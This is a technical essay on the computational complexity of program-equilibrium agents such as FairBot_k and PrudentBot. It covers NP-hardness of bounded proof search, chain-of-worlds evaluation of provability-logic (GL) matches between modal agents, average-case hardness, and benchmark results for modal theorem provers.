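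Pudlák (2017) points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that an algorithm can check a theory's proofs in polynomial time if the theory's axioms are recognizable in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP for every such theory, including PA.

For PA, a short argument shows that the problem is also NP-hard. It starts from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. This is the task of deciding whether the variables of a propositional formula F can be set to true or false so that F is true. The argument then uses the arithmetical sentence "some setting of the variables makes F true".

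- If F is satisfiable, this sentence has a short proof, which writes down one setting that works and evaluates F step by step. The proof's length is at most some polynomial in the length of F.
- If F is not satisfiable, the sentence is false. Since PA is sound, the sentence has no proof of any length.

A fast way to decide whether a sentence has a proof within that polynomial length would therefore give a fast way to solve satisfiability and every other problem in NP.

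The same construction gives a hard opponent for FairBot_k. The opponent contains a formula F and tries every setting of its variables. It cooperates if some setting makes F true, and defects otherwise. If F is satisfiable, a setting that makes it true gives a short proof that the opponent will cooperate. If F is not satisfiable, the opponent defects and no such proof exists. So for a suitable k, predicting whether FairBot_k will cooperate with this opponent is as hard as satisfiability. With 300 variables, the opponent may have to try 2^300 settings before it acts, which the rules of the game allow because it only has to halt eventually.

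### What changes when k is in binary

k appears in binary in FairBot_k's source code, and complexity theory measures time against the length of the input. A proof within the budget can therefore be exponentially longer than the input, whereas it would be no longer than the input if k were written in unary. Checking a proof that long takes exponential time, so the argument that the problem belongs to NP no longer works.

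No algorithm can solve the binary version in polynomial time, even if P = NP. The argument for Gödel's minimum also works in PA, where F can be a short formula that contains the number in binary. It shows that the time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of k, which is exponential in the number of digits of k.

The unary version compares the time needed to find a proof with the time needed to read it, while the binary version compares the work of settling a match with the length of the programs. Each extra binary digit doubles the budget, so an author can easily commit an agent to a search that nobody could complete.

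It also matters that k counts symbols rather than lines. Buss (1991) proved in *The undecidability of k-provability* that for the sequent calculus, a standard format for formal proofs, no algorithm can always decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines. Lines can be of any length, so even a small k leaves infinitely many texts to consider. It might therefore be impossible to write a program for a FairBot that used such a limit.

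### Settling for a longer proof

FairBot_k does not need the shortest proof, but letting the search return a somewhat longer one does not help in PA. When F is not satisfiable, the sentence "some setting of the variables makes F true" has no proof of any length, so a search that returned longer proofs would still reveal which formulas are satisfiable.

A weaker proof system, with fewer rules, is not necessarily easier to search. Resolution, the basis of most modern programs for solving satisfiability problems, has essentially one rule. It works on lists of clauses, where each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". From "A or x" and "B or not x", it infers "A or B". A refutation derives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, and so shows that the clauses on the list cannot all be true. For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" together give "x", which with "not x" gives the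 empty clause.

Atserias and Müller proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a refutation of a list of clauses in time polynomial in the size of the list plus the length of its shortest refutation. Subexponential time is not enough either, unless every problem in NP has a subexponential algorithm.

Their proof turns any formula F of a standard form into a list of clauses G, of size r, with a large gap between two cases:

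- If F is satisfiable, G has a refutation of fewer than r^c lines.
- If F is not satisfiable, every refutation of G has more than 2^(r^(1/d)) lines.

The constant c can be as close to 1 as one likes, and d as close to 2. For r = 10,000, the gap is roughly between 10,000 lines and 2^100 (about 10^30) lines. One could therefore solve satisfiability by running a fast search algorithm on G for a polynomial number of steps and checking whether it finds a refutation.

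G is itself a claim about proofs. It amounts, roughly, to "F has a Resolution refutation of a certain length". If F is satisfiable, this claim is easy to refute. Take a setting that makes F true and go through the alleged refutation line by line, finding something true in each line. The last line is the empty clause, which contains nothing true, so the refutation cannot exist. If F is not satisfiable, there is no such setting to follow. Refuting G then means proving that F has no short refutation, and Atserias and Müller showed that Resolution can do this only at enormous length. (They had to use a more complicated version of G, because they could not prove the result for the simplest one.)

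Stronger systems are no easier to search. Atserias and Müller recount that Krajíček and Pudlák ruled out fast search for a much stronger propositional system, assuming RSA encryption is secure. Restricting Resolution does make the search easier. Beame and Pitassi found a search algorithm that takes only slightly more than polynomial time for tree-like Resolution, in which a line must be derived again each time it is used. But tree-like refutations can be exponentially longer than ordinary ones, so the agent might be searching faster for a much longer proof. Resolution also cannot express "for all k", which the Löbian argument needs to stay short.

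An agent cannot count on finding a proof in reasonable time just because a short one exists. Worst-case hardness does not determine how often hard cases arise in practice.

### Levin's optimal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that is, in one sense, as fast as any other. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a 2^−ℓ share of the time. Whenever a program outputs a text, the method checks whether the text is a proof of the sentence in question, and it stops when it finds one.

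If some program of ℓ bits finds the proof in t steps, including the time to check it, Levin search finds it within about 2^ℓ · t steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the sentence or the proof, so Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than the best proof-finding program. If P = NP, Levin search would already be a polynomial-time method for finding proofs.

The constant makes the method useless in practice. It is about 10^301 for a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code. For a program of 100 kilobytes, still small for a theorem prover, it is about 10^240,000, far more than the number of texts to try, 2^14,000. Levin search never does much worse than trying all the texts, because one of the programs it runs contains the proof and prints it. It can do much better only if a program much shorter than the proof can produce it. But the computer running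 since the Big Bang would have run a 118-bit program for only about one step.

Levin search doesn't require knowing which search program is good, but the factor 2^ℓ makes it slower, so an agent's author does better to pick one good program and run only that. If every program takes exponential time on some family of sentences, so does Levin search.

### No method can verify every opponent

Even with unlimited time, an agent could not give the right answer about every opponent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of what a program does, such as "returns C when it reads FairBot_k", and not to properties of its text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have a given property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

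For any program M, we can write an opponent that runs M and then cooperates. This opponent cooperates if and only if M halts. A method that could verify every opponent would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The difficulty remains even though the game admits only programs that halt. Let V be a program that always halts and predicts whether its opponent will cooperate with it. An opponent can run V on the opponent's own code and do the opposite of what V predicts, which makes V wrong about that opponent.

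FairBot_k never wrongly predicts cooperation, but it fails to recognize some programs that do cooperate. One such opponent runs FairBot_k on the opponent's own code and then does the opposite of what FairBot_k does. If FairBot_k found a proof that this opponent cooperates, FairBot_k would cooperate and the opponent would defect, so PA would have proved something false. FairBot_k therefore finds no proof and defects, and the opponent cooperates. Raising k doesn't help, because the opponent runs whichever version of FairBot_k it meets.

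Verification is possible for narrower classes of opponent. If an opponent always finishes within a million steps, an agent with somewhat more time can run it and see what it does. Two agents cannot verify each other this way, because they cannot each have more time than the other. Tennenholtz's programs have no loops, so they always finish quickly, but they cannot express an open-ended search for proofs. For idealized agents that are formulas about provability, an algorithm can determine the outcome of every match, although the decision problem for the underlying logic is PSPACE-complete.

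### Choosing code that is easy to verify

These results concern the worst possible opponents, and players who submit such programs mostly hurt themselves. The program that does the opposite of FairBot_k cooperates while FairBot_k defects, so its author gets 0. A defector gains nothing from code that is hard to analyze, because FairBot_k defects whenever its proof search fails. A player who wants FairBot_k's cooperation has good reason to submit a program whose cooperation is easy to prove. Rice's theorem allows this, since it rules out only a method that works for all programs, and many individual programs, such as CooperateBot, are easy to verify.

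Critch and colleagues think this incentive could spread through a population of programs, because FairBot_k also cooperates with agents that reward verifiable cooperation. One of their open problems is to find the conditions under which a whole population would come to reward verifiable cooperation.

A proof can be hard to find even when the code is easy to verify. FairBot_k is only a few lines long, but nobody knows the length of the shortest proof that two copies cooperate, or how long a good search would take to find it. A program's author may well know the proof, but FairBot_k cannot accept one from its opponent. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots written for an existing proof assistant such as Coq, with a well-guided search, could halt and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer.

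They also ask how much the two implementations could differ before this stopped working, and expect a trade-off between flexibility and speed. If everyone wrote agents to one detailed standard, each agent could try the standard proof first and finish almost at once. But an agent written to another standard might then fail verification even though it would have cooperated. If the standard allowed only a single text, the agents would be CliqueBots.

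Simple code may also be worse at whatever else the program has to do. Levine describes a trading bot that outperforms human traders although its creators cannot explain why it is profitable. He argues that competition pushes people to rely on such systems. A player who replaced the bot with a program that others could verify might gain their cooperation but lose the profits. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not include that loss, since every program there can choose C or D equally well.

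## How cheaply can the outcome between modal agents be computed?

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A short calculation with "true" and "false" shows how two modal agents treat each other, without a search for proofs in PA. For matches between FairBot and PrudentBot, one can do the calculation by hand. It is surprising that such a short calculation is enough, because the logic that describes modal agents is PSPACE-complete.

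### Agents as formulas of provability logic

Provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb) has the usual connectives, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), letters such as p and q that stand for unspecified sentences, and the box □, which means "PA proves". So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction. The characteristic axiom of GL is Löb's theorem written as a formula, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. GL has no symbols for numbers, programs or proof lengths. Robert Solovay proved that its theorems are exactly the modal principles that PA can prove about its own provability, as Lyon and Taher (2026) recount in *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents*.

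A modal agent decides whether to cooperate using a formula of GL about its opponent's actions toward it and toward certain simpler agents. For every opponent, PA must be able to prove that the agent cooperates exactly when the formula holds. Below, X(Y) means "X cooperates with Y".

| Agent | Cooperates with an opponent X exactly when |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ |
| DefectBot | ⊥ |
| FairBot | □X(FairBot) |
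| PrudentBot | □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)) |

The second half of PrudentBot's formula is its test in PA+1. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence holds if PA is consistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

Every mention of the opponent's action must appear inside a box. Without this rule, an agent could copy its opponent's action. If two such agents met, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit their definitions, so the definitions would not determine the outcome.

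An agent may also consult other agents, but only those of lower rank, which prevents circular definitions. FairBot consults no other agent and has rank 0, while PrudentBot consults DefectBot and has rank 1. PrudentBot needs a rank above 0 because it provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. A rank-0 agent's formula depends only on the opponent's action toward that agent, so it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

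CliqueBot is not a modal agent at any rank. A modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike, but CliqueBot cooperates with its exact copy and defects against a copy with an added comment.

### Evaluating a match on a chain of worlds

The calculation uses a standard device from modal logic, a row of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every formula is true or false at each world. If a formula is built with ordinary connectives such as "and" or "not", its truth at a world depends only on the truth of its parts at that world. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower-numbered world.

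No world is accessible from world 0, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. At every higher world □⊥ is false, because world 0 is accessible and ⊥ is false there. An agent's formula refers to its opponent only inside boxes, so the actions at any world depend only on lower worlds. We can therefore fill in a table of actions from left to right, and each agent's real action is the value its entries have once they stop changing.

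When two FairBots meet, each cooperates at a world in the chain if the other cooperates at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so both cooperate there, and therefore also at world 1. Ordinary induction, which takes the place of Löb's theorem on the chain, then shows that both cooperate at every world.

The next table covers FairBot against PrudentBot and PrudentBot against CooperateBot.

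| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot's action toward PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot's action toward FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot's action toward CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

Filling in the FairBot rows starts with PrudentBot's test of how FairBot treats DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot(DefectBot) is □⊥. The formula inside PrudentBot's second box is then ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, which is true at every world, so FairBot passes the test at every world. Each agent then cooperates at a world if the other cooperates at all lower worlds, and the induction for two FairBots applies again.

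Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first box is true everywhere because CooperateBot always cooperates. The second box now contains ¬□⊥ → ¬⊤, which is true only at world 0, the only world where □⊥ is true. The second box itself is true at world 0, which sees no worlds, and at world 1, which sees only world 0. World 2 and every higher world see world 1, where the content is false, so PrudentBot defects at all of them.

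If PrudentBot ran both tests in plain PA, its second condition against FairBot would be □¬FairBot(DefectBot), which is □¬□⊥. Since ¬□⊥ is false at world 0, □¬□⊥ is false from world 1 upward, and PrudentBot defects at those worlds. FairBot then defects from world 2 upward. The extra axiom of PA+1 prevents this because the second condition no longer depends on what FairBot does at world 0.

### Why the settled value is the real action

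The worlds are a tool for calculating the agents' real actions, which are facts of ordinary arithmetic. The link between worlds and actions goes back to a problem that the logician Harvey Friedman listed as open in 1975. He asked whether an algorithm could tell which sentences are true among those built from "PA is consistent" using "not", "and" and "PA remains consistent if we add X as an axiom", where X is any sentence already built. Boolos (1976), in *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency*, showed that one can.

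These sentences correspond to the formulas of GL that contain no letters. Every such formula is equivalent in GL to a Boolean combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. Since PA is sound, each formula in this list is false in arithmetic. On the chain, □⊥ is false from world 1 onward, □□⊥ from world 2 and □□□⊥ from world 3. A combination uses only finitely many of them, so from some world onward they are all false, and the combination has the same truth value as in arithmetic.

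A match is a pair of definitions that refer to each other. Barasz and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem for GL to show that such a pair always has a solution without sentence letters, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The solution for PrudentBot against CooperateBot is □□⊥, and for FairBot against PrudentBot it is ⊤. Two modal agents' actions toward each other therefore depend only on their formulas, not on the rest of their code.

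The lower worlds also determine which theories can prove a formula. PA proves a formula without letters exactly when it is true at every world, PA+1 when it is true from world 1 upward, and PA+2 (PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent) when it is true from world 2 upward. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot starts at world 2, so PA+2 can prove it but PA+1 cannot. Barasz and colleagues give a proof in PA+2.

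It is easy to make mistakes when working out these matches with formulas alone. Arbital's article *Modal combat* considers a contrary agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. Against FairBot, the contrary agent defects at worlds 0 and 1 and cooperates from world 2, while FairBot cooperates at world 0 and defects after that. The contrary agent's action is therefore equivalent to ¬□□⊥. The article derives an equivalent formula but calls it false in arithmetic. It is true, because a sound PA does not prove its own inconsistency. So the contrary agent cooperates and gets a payoff of 0, since FairBot defects, as the article correctly says.

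Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a computer program for this kind of calculation and used it to check the paper's results. MIRI researchers later extended the program to other decision problems. For one of these problems, its output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and they found the mistake when they rechecked the proof.

### Why the calculation is fast

Going up the chain, a boxed formula can change at most once, from true to false. For □φ to be true at world 5, φ has to be true at worlds 0 to 4, and for □φ to be true at world 6, φ has to be true at world 5 as well. If φ is false at some world, □φ is false at every higher world, because every higher world sees that one.

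The boxed formulas at a world determine everything else there, including the agents' actions and the contents of the boxes. Together, the boxes and their contents determine which boxes are true at the next world. So if two neighboring worlds agree on every boxed formula, all later worlds agree with them too. If a match involves m different boxed formulas, each new world before the values settle must turn at least one of them from true to false, which can happen at most m times. The values therefore settle by world m, so computing the m + 1 worlds from 0 to m is always enough. An agent's action may switch back and forth before then, since its formula can combine boxes with "not", but it settles once the boxes do.

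If the definitions contain s symbols in total, they contain at most s boxes, and evaluating each world takes a number of steps roughly proportional to s, so the whole calculation takes about s² steps. For definitions with 10,000 symbols, that is about 100 million steps, or about a second on a laptop.

Computing the outcome of PrudentBot's match against FairBot also required finding FairBot's action toward DefectBot, and agents of higher rank may need many such side matches. Each side match pairs an agent from one player's description with an agent from the other's. If one description involves 20 agents and the other 30, there are at most 600 pairs. The total length of the definitions is at most a small multiple of the product of the two descriptions' lengths, so the computation still takes polynomial time.

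The WaitFairBot agents, which Barasz and colleagues introduced to show that modal agents can fail to predict a slow enough opponent, come close to the limit of m + 1 worlds. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if a row of K + 1 boxes followed by ⊥ is false and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates. Against CooperateBot, it defects at worlds 0 to K and cooperates from world K + 1. The match has K + 2 different boxed formulas, so the values settle one world earlier than the argument guarantees.

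This doesn't make the calculation slow relative to the length of its input, because the formula for WaitFairBot_K contains a row of K + 1 boxes. If the notation allowed "a million boxes" as an abbreviation, a very short formula could take a million worlds to settle. Writing the budget k in binary had the same effect on proof search.

### Where the PSPACE-completeness of GL comes from

The literature on GL supports the argument for formulas without letters. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, and Kudinov and Rybakov (2025), in *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)*, state that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether GL proves such a formula. Both papers cite earlier work by Chagrov and Rybakov.

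That result applies to single formulas, but a match is given as a set of definitions that refer to each other. One could first solve these definitions for a single formula without letters, but repeatedly substituting one definition into another can make the formula exponentially long. Evaluating the definitions directly on the chain avoids this growth. The polynomial bound for matches therefore follows from the counting argument above, regardless of the length of the solved formula.

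Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply that P = PSPACE, and therefore that P = NP. The difficulty comes from propositional letters, which have no definition. GL proves a formula containing a letter p only if the formula holds whatever sentence p stands for. The calculation can find the value of FairBot(PrudentBot) at each world because FairBot(PrudentBot) is defined.

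With letters, a single chain is no longer enough. For example, this formula is true at every world of the chain, whatever p and q are:

□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p)

GL does not prove the formula. Both halves are false at a world that has access to two others, if neither of those has access to the other and p but not q is true at one, while q but not p is true at the other. A general procedure for GL has to consider branching arrangements like this one, and Lyon and Taher note that the smallest arrangement that refutes a formula can be exponentially large. Their algorithm uses only polynomial memory because it builds one branch at a time and returns only "yes" or "no".

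Pakhomov recounts that deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete even when the formula has only one letter. Kudinov and Rybakov show that one letter is also enough to make the problem hard for GL.3, the logic of worlds arranged in a chain without branches. The letter can be true at world 3, false at world 4 and true again at world 5, so it can encode a list of independent true-or-false choices, one for each world. Deciding whether GL.3 proves a one-letter formula is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is true under every setting of its variables, which is a coNP-complete problem. A match between modal agents involves no such choices, because the agents' definitions fix every value.

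Formulas without letters are not easy to evaluate in every modal logic. K4 resembles GL but lacks Löb's axiom, and *Logics with the axiom of convergence* (2025) notes that K4 is PSPACE-complete even for formulas without letters. Löb's axiom rules out endless sequences of worlds in which each sees the next. Without letters, worlds can then differ only in the length of the longest sequence that starts from them, which is what a world's number on the chain records.

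Answering a question about all opponents at once still requires solving the hard problem. For example, checking whether two agents' formulas always lead to the same action requires treating the opponent's actions as sentence letters. Someone designing an agent may well ask such questions, but an agent that faces one known opponent does not need to.

Agents could also use theories much stronger than PA+1. Pakhomov studies a logic called GLP, which has a separate box for each of an infinite series of increasingly strong notions of provability. Deciding whether a formula without propositional variables is a theorem of GLP is in P if the number of different boxes is fixed, and PSPACE-complete if formulas may use any number of them. PrudentBot does not need the extra boxes, because the ordinary box can express provability in PA+1.

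### What the calculation leaves out

The box in GL refers to proofs of any length, so the calculation gives the actions of agents with unlimited proof search. Arbital describes these agents as having a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells them whether any program halts. In the calculation, two FairBots always cooperate, but two copies of FairBot_k defect if k is too small. The calculation doesn't show how large k must be for them to cooperate, no matter how many worlds it includes.

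Checking the same calculation more carefully does not help with this. Duclaux and colleagues describe Berns's Lean library ModalAgents (2026), which formalizes the agents of the 2014 paper. The library uses unbounded provability, so it has no proof lengths either. PrudentBot may not reach the calculated outcome even with a very large budget, because its DefectBot test requires a proof that another agent's search fails, and a bounded agent cannot get that proof simply by moving to a stronger system.

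The calculation also covers only matches between modal agents. Barasz and colleagues illustrate the risk from other opponents with JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot act identically toward every opponent, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But an opponent that reads source code could cooperate only with programs whose text exactly matches FairBot's. JustBot would cooperate with this opponent and get 0, while FairBot would get 2.

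A bounded agent could still use the calculation in place of a proof search. It would take the opponent's formula, work through the chain in polynomial time, and play the action on which the chain settles. But the formula would have to describe the opponent's code accurately. A program that always defects could come with FairBot's formula attached, and an agent that trusted the formula would cooperate with it. Even FairBot_k does not fit FairBot's formula exactly, because it ignores proofs longer than k.

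The players could solve this by agreeing to each submit a formula of their choice together with a standard interpreter, which carries out the chain calculation. The interpreter would first check that the opponent's interpreter has the same text, and defect if it does not. Two players who both chose FairBot's formula would cooperate within seconds. Neither could gain by switching, because no other formula can exploit FairBot's and the standard interpreter would defect against a different interpreter. The interpreters would have to match as exactly as two CliqueBots do, so they would defect against an ordinary FairBot_k.

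## Are typical instances easier than the worst case?

Proof search in PA is NP-hard, and deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, but both results concern the hardest inputs. A problem can be hard on some inputs and still be easy on nearly all the inputs that arise in practice. An agent might therefore verify most of its opponents quickly, even though no method can verify all of them.

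### "Typical" depends on a distribution

An algorithm's average running time on inputs of length n depends on how likely each input is, while its worst-case running time does not. Average-case complexity therefore studies a problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs, and the same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another.

In 1986 Levin, who also devised the optimal search method, proposed the standard definition of "easy on average". It requires that some fixed root of the running time, such as its square root or tenth root, have an average that grows no faster than n, the input length in bits. Slow inputs are acceptable as long as they become rarer as they become slower. The more obvious definition, a polynomial average running time, depends too much on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every input of n bits except one, on which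 it takes 2^n steps. If all inputs are equally likely, the average is about n + 1 steps. On a machine that needs t² steps for what the first machine does in t, the bad input takes 4^n steps, and the average jumps to about 2^n. The problem would go from easy to hard because of a slowdown that makes no difference to membership in P.

Even if an agent's opponents are random programs, with shorter programs more likely, they aren't necessarily easy to verify. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that under a distribution of roughly this kind, the average case is as bad as the worst case. If some program of ℓ bits outputs a given input, the distribution gives that input a weight of at least about 2^−ℓ. For any algorithm A, a short program can go through all inputs of length n and output the one on which A is slowest. That program needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 lg n bits to specify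 n, so the slowest input has a weight of at least some constant divided by n². If A takes exponential time on that input, its average time is exponential too.

### Random propositional formulas

Satisfiability is the best-studied case. In random 3-SAT, each clause joins three variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how long a standard backtracking procedure took on such formulas. The time was short at low ratios of clauses to variables, rose to a sharp peak at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and fell again at higher ratios.

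About half of the formulas are satisfiable at the peak of difficulty. With few clauses, many settings of the variables work and the procedure soon finds one. With many clauses, a few guesses produce a contradiction, so the procedure can abandon each attempt early. Near the threshold, it has to set many variables before a wrong guess produces a contradiction.

Formulas well above the threshold are almost never satisfiable. A random clause rules out one setting in eight, so a given setting satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. With n variables, the expected number of satisfying settings is 2^n · (7/8)^m. For 100 variables and 600 clauses this is about 1/50,000, so at most about one such formula in 50,000 is satisfiable.

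Formulas above the threshold are easy only compared with those at the peak. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that for each fixed ratio of six or more clauses per variable, there is a positive number ε such that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, a random formula is unsatisfiable and every Resolution refutation of it contains at least (1 + ε)^n clauses. Most modern satisfiability programs in effect produce a Resolution refutation when they answer "unsatisfiable", so they need exponential time on these formulas. Raising the ratio makes the refutations shorter, but at any fixed ratio their length still grows exponentially with n.

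So there is a natural distribution under which nearly every instance is hard for Resolution. NP-completeness alone doesn't imply anything of the kind.

The theorem does not extend to PA, a far stronger system that can refute some formulas with much shorter proofs. Pigeonhole formulas, for example, state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that Resolution needs exponentially long refutations of these formulas, but PA can refute each one with a short proof because it can prove the pigeonhole principle for all n at once. A random formula has no such obvious pattern for a general argument to use.

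### Random modal formulas

Researchers extended the random test to modal logic. Their generator builds clauses as before, but any of the three places in a clause may hold a boxed clause instead of a variable. The clause inside the box may contain further boxes, down to a chosen depth. In early experiments, running time similarly rose and then fell as the number of clauses increased, and the formulas went from nearly all satisfiable to nearly all unsatisfiable.

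Modal formulas, however, can be accidentally easy in more ways. In 1997, Ullrich Hustadt and Renate Schmidt pointed out that an early random test set contained many trivial formulas, and solving those quickly is little evidence of a prover's quality. In *A New General Method to Generate Random Modal Formulae*, Patel-Schneider and Sebastiani (2011) considered none of the existing generators very satisfactory. They repaired the best-known one and generalized it so that it could in principle produce any input. Its output is still not necessarily typical of formulas from other sources, because whoever runs the generator chooses the number of variables, the depth and the mixture of boxes and variables, and those choices determine how hard the formulas are.

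### How modal provers perform

Most experiments concern K, the basic modal logic, which puts no conditions on which worlds see which. K is also PSPACE-complete. *Automated Reasoning in Modal and Description Logics via SAT Encoding* (2014) used about 14,000 formulas from three suites, the only public ones for this logic that its authors knew of:

- **Logics Workbench (LWB).** Each family follows a pattern that someone designed, with a number that sets the size. Families come in a provable and an unprovable version.
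- **Random modal clauses.** These come from generators of the kind just described.
- **Translated quantified Boolean formulas.** A quantified Boolean formula makes a claim such as "for every x there is a y such that...", where x and y are true or false. Deciding whether such claims are true is itself PSPACE-complete, and a translation turns them into modal formulas.

Provers now solve nearly all of the third suite, even though it might seem the hardest. It contains 617 satisfiable and 399 unsatisfiable problems. In *Modal CEGAR-tableaux with RECAR and resolution-based SAT-shortcuts*, Goré and Kikkert (2026) combined two provers and solved all but one of the problems on an ordinary desktop processor.

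The two provers are weak on different kinds of problems. Goré and Kikkert's CEGARBox++ tries to build an arrangement of worlds in which the formula is true. It solved all the unsatisfiable problems but ran out of time on some satisfiable ones, because the arrangement can be enormous. If every world needs two successors, 30 levels require about a billion worlds. The other prover, KSP, uses a modal version of resolution, deriving consequences until it finds a contradiction or has nothing new to derive, so it never has to write out the worlds. It was strong on satisfiable problems but weaker on unsatisfiable ones.

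The combination runs KSP and CEGARBox++ at the same time. KSP works upward from the most deeply nested layer of the formula and passes on the clauses it derives. When CEGARBox++ reaches a world in a layer that KSP has finished, it only has to check whether the variables there have a consistent setting, and it can skip all the worlds below. On some satisfiable problems the pair was 100 times faster than KSP alone, far more than a second processor could explain. Goré and Kikkert also tried making CEGARBox++ look for smaller arrangements by merging successors where possible. That version did worse than the original, probably because small arrangements often don't exist, so the search for them is wasted.

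The combination only equaled CEGARBox++ on the random clauses and was slower on the LWB formulas, where KSP's way of preparing a formula produces about twice as many clauses.

Solving a fixed collection also gives little information about how the work grows with size. The LWB families are more informative because their formulas get steadily larger. In *Efficient Decision Procedures for RNmatrix Semantics*, Leme, Olarte and Pimentel (2026) ran three provers on LWB families for S4, a logic in which every world sees itself and everything its successors see. The table shows how many instances each prover solved within one minute for six of the 18 families.

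| Family | KSP | MetTeL² | TRiNity |
|---|---|---|---|
| grz, provable | 46 | 0 | 20 |
| 45, provable | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| ipc, unprovable | 38 | 3 | 100 |
| md, unprovable | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| ph (pigeonhole), provable | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| branch, unprovable | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Leme and colleagues' prover, TRiNity, solved 100 instances of one family and a single instance of another. The "branch" formulas force each world to have several different successors, so a prover that builds the worlds must build a tree that grows exponentially with depth. The pigeonhole family contains the same obstacle that Haken found in propositional logic. Both families are highly regular and have short descriptions, so structure alone does not make a formula easy.

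The ranking of the provers also changes from row to row, so difficulty in these tables often depends on the method. TRiNity solved more than twice as many of the unprovable ipc formulas as KSP, but KSP solved more than twice as many of the provable grz formulas as TRiNity.

"Hard" can also mean hard in a particular encoding. Leme and colleagues tested provers on intuitionistic logic, which drops classical logic's rule that every statement is either true or false. KSP can handle intuitionistic formulas only after they are translated into S4. On one family of 100 formulas, it solved 44 within two minutes each, while the other provers solved all 100. Leme and colleagues suggest that KSP did worse because the translation nests boxes too deeply. On the hardest family, KSP solved 116 of 252 formulas, while intuitR, a prover designed for intuitionistic logic, solved 242.

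An older experiment shows the same effect. *On the Relational Translation Method for Propositional Modal Logics* (2021) reports that OTTER, a general-purpose theorem prover, proved 51 of 72 theorems of K in under 10 seconds each, but needed more than 1,000 seconds for each of 12 others. Some of those 12 became easy in a different modal logic. For example, OTTER took under 10 seconds to prove one of the implications involved when it could use the axioms of K4 directly.

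An agent's choice of proof system and notation could therefore matter as much as its opponent's behavior. Two agents might both fail on a question that a specialized prover would settle at once if each searches in a system unsuited to the other's code.

### Provers for GL

There is much less evidence about GL itself. The Logics Workbench included a GL prover, called KW, but its benchmark families cover K, KT and S4. Rajeev Goré and Jack Kelly implemented another GL prover in 2007.

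The best-documented recent prover for the provability logic GL runs inside HOL Light, a proof assistant in which a small trusted core checks every theorem. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) present a procedure that takes a formula of GL and either proves it as a HOL Light theorem or describes an arrangement of worlds in which the formula is false.

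The procedure supposes that the formula is false at some world and works out what follows. If □φ is false at a world, that world must see another world where φ is false. GL rules out endless sequences of worlds, so one of the worlds where φ is false must see only worlds where φ is true. □φ is therefore true at that world, and the procedure adds a new world where φ is false and □φ is true. □φ then also holds at every later world on the same branch, so the branch never needs a second new world to make φ false. Each boxed formula can therefore add at most one world to a branch, and the search must end.

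A procedure that is guaranteed to end can still take a long time. Maggesi and Perini Brogi rejected a simpler method, which would check the formula in every arrangement up to a certain size, partly because it belongs to EXPSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Lyon and Taher report that Maggesi and Perini Brogi also place their finished procedure in EXPSPACE and describe PSPACE as "the ideal goal". The procedure needs this much memory partly because it outputs a falsifying arrangement, which is useful but can be exponentially large.

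The algorithm that Lyon and Taher published in June 2026 reaches that goal by giving up this output. If a formula has N subformulas, each branch adds at most N worlds, and memory use grows at most in proportion to N^4. Ignoring the constant factor, that is 100 million units of memory for 100 subformulas and a trillion for 1,000. The bound applies only to memory, so the algorithm may still have to go through exponentially many branches one after another. Lyon and Taher give pseudocode and a proof that it is correct, but no implementation or running times.

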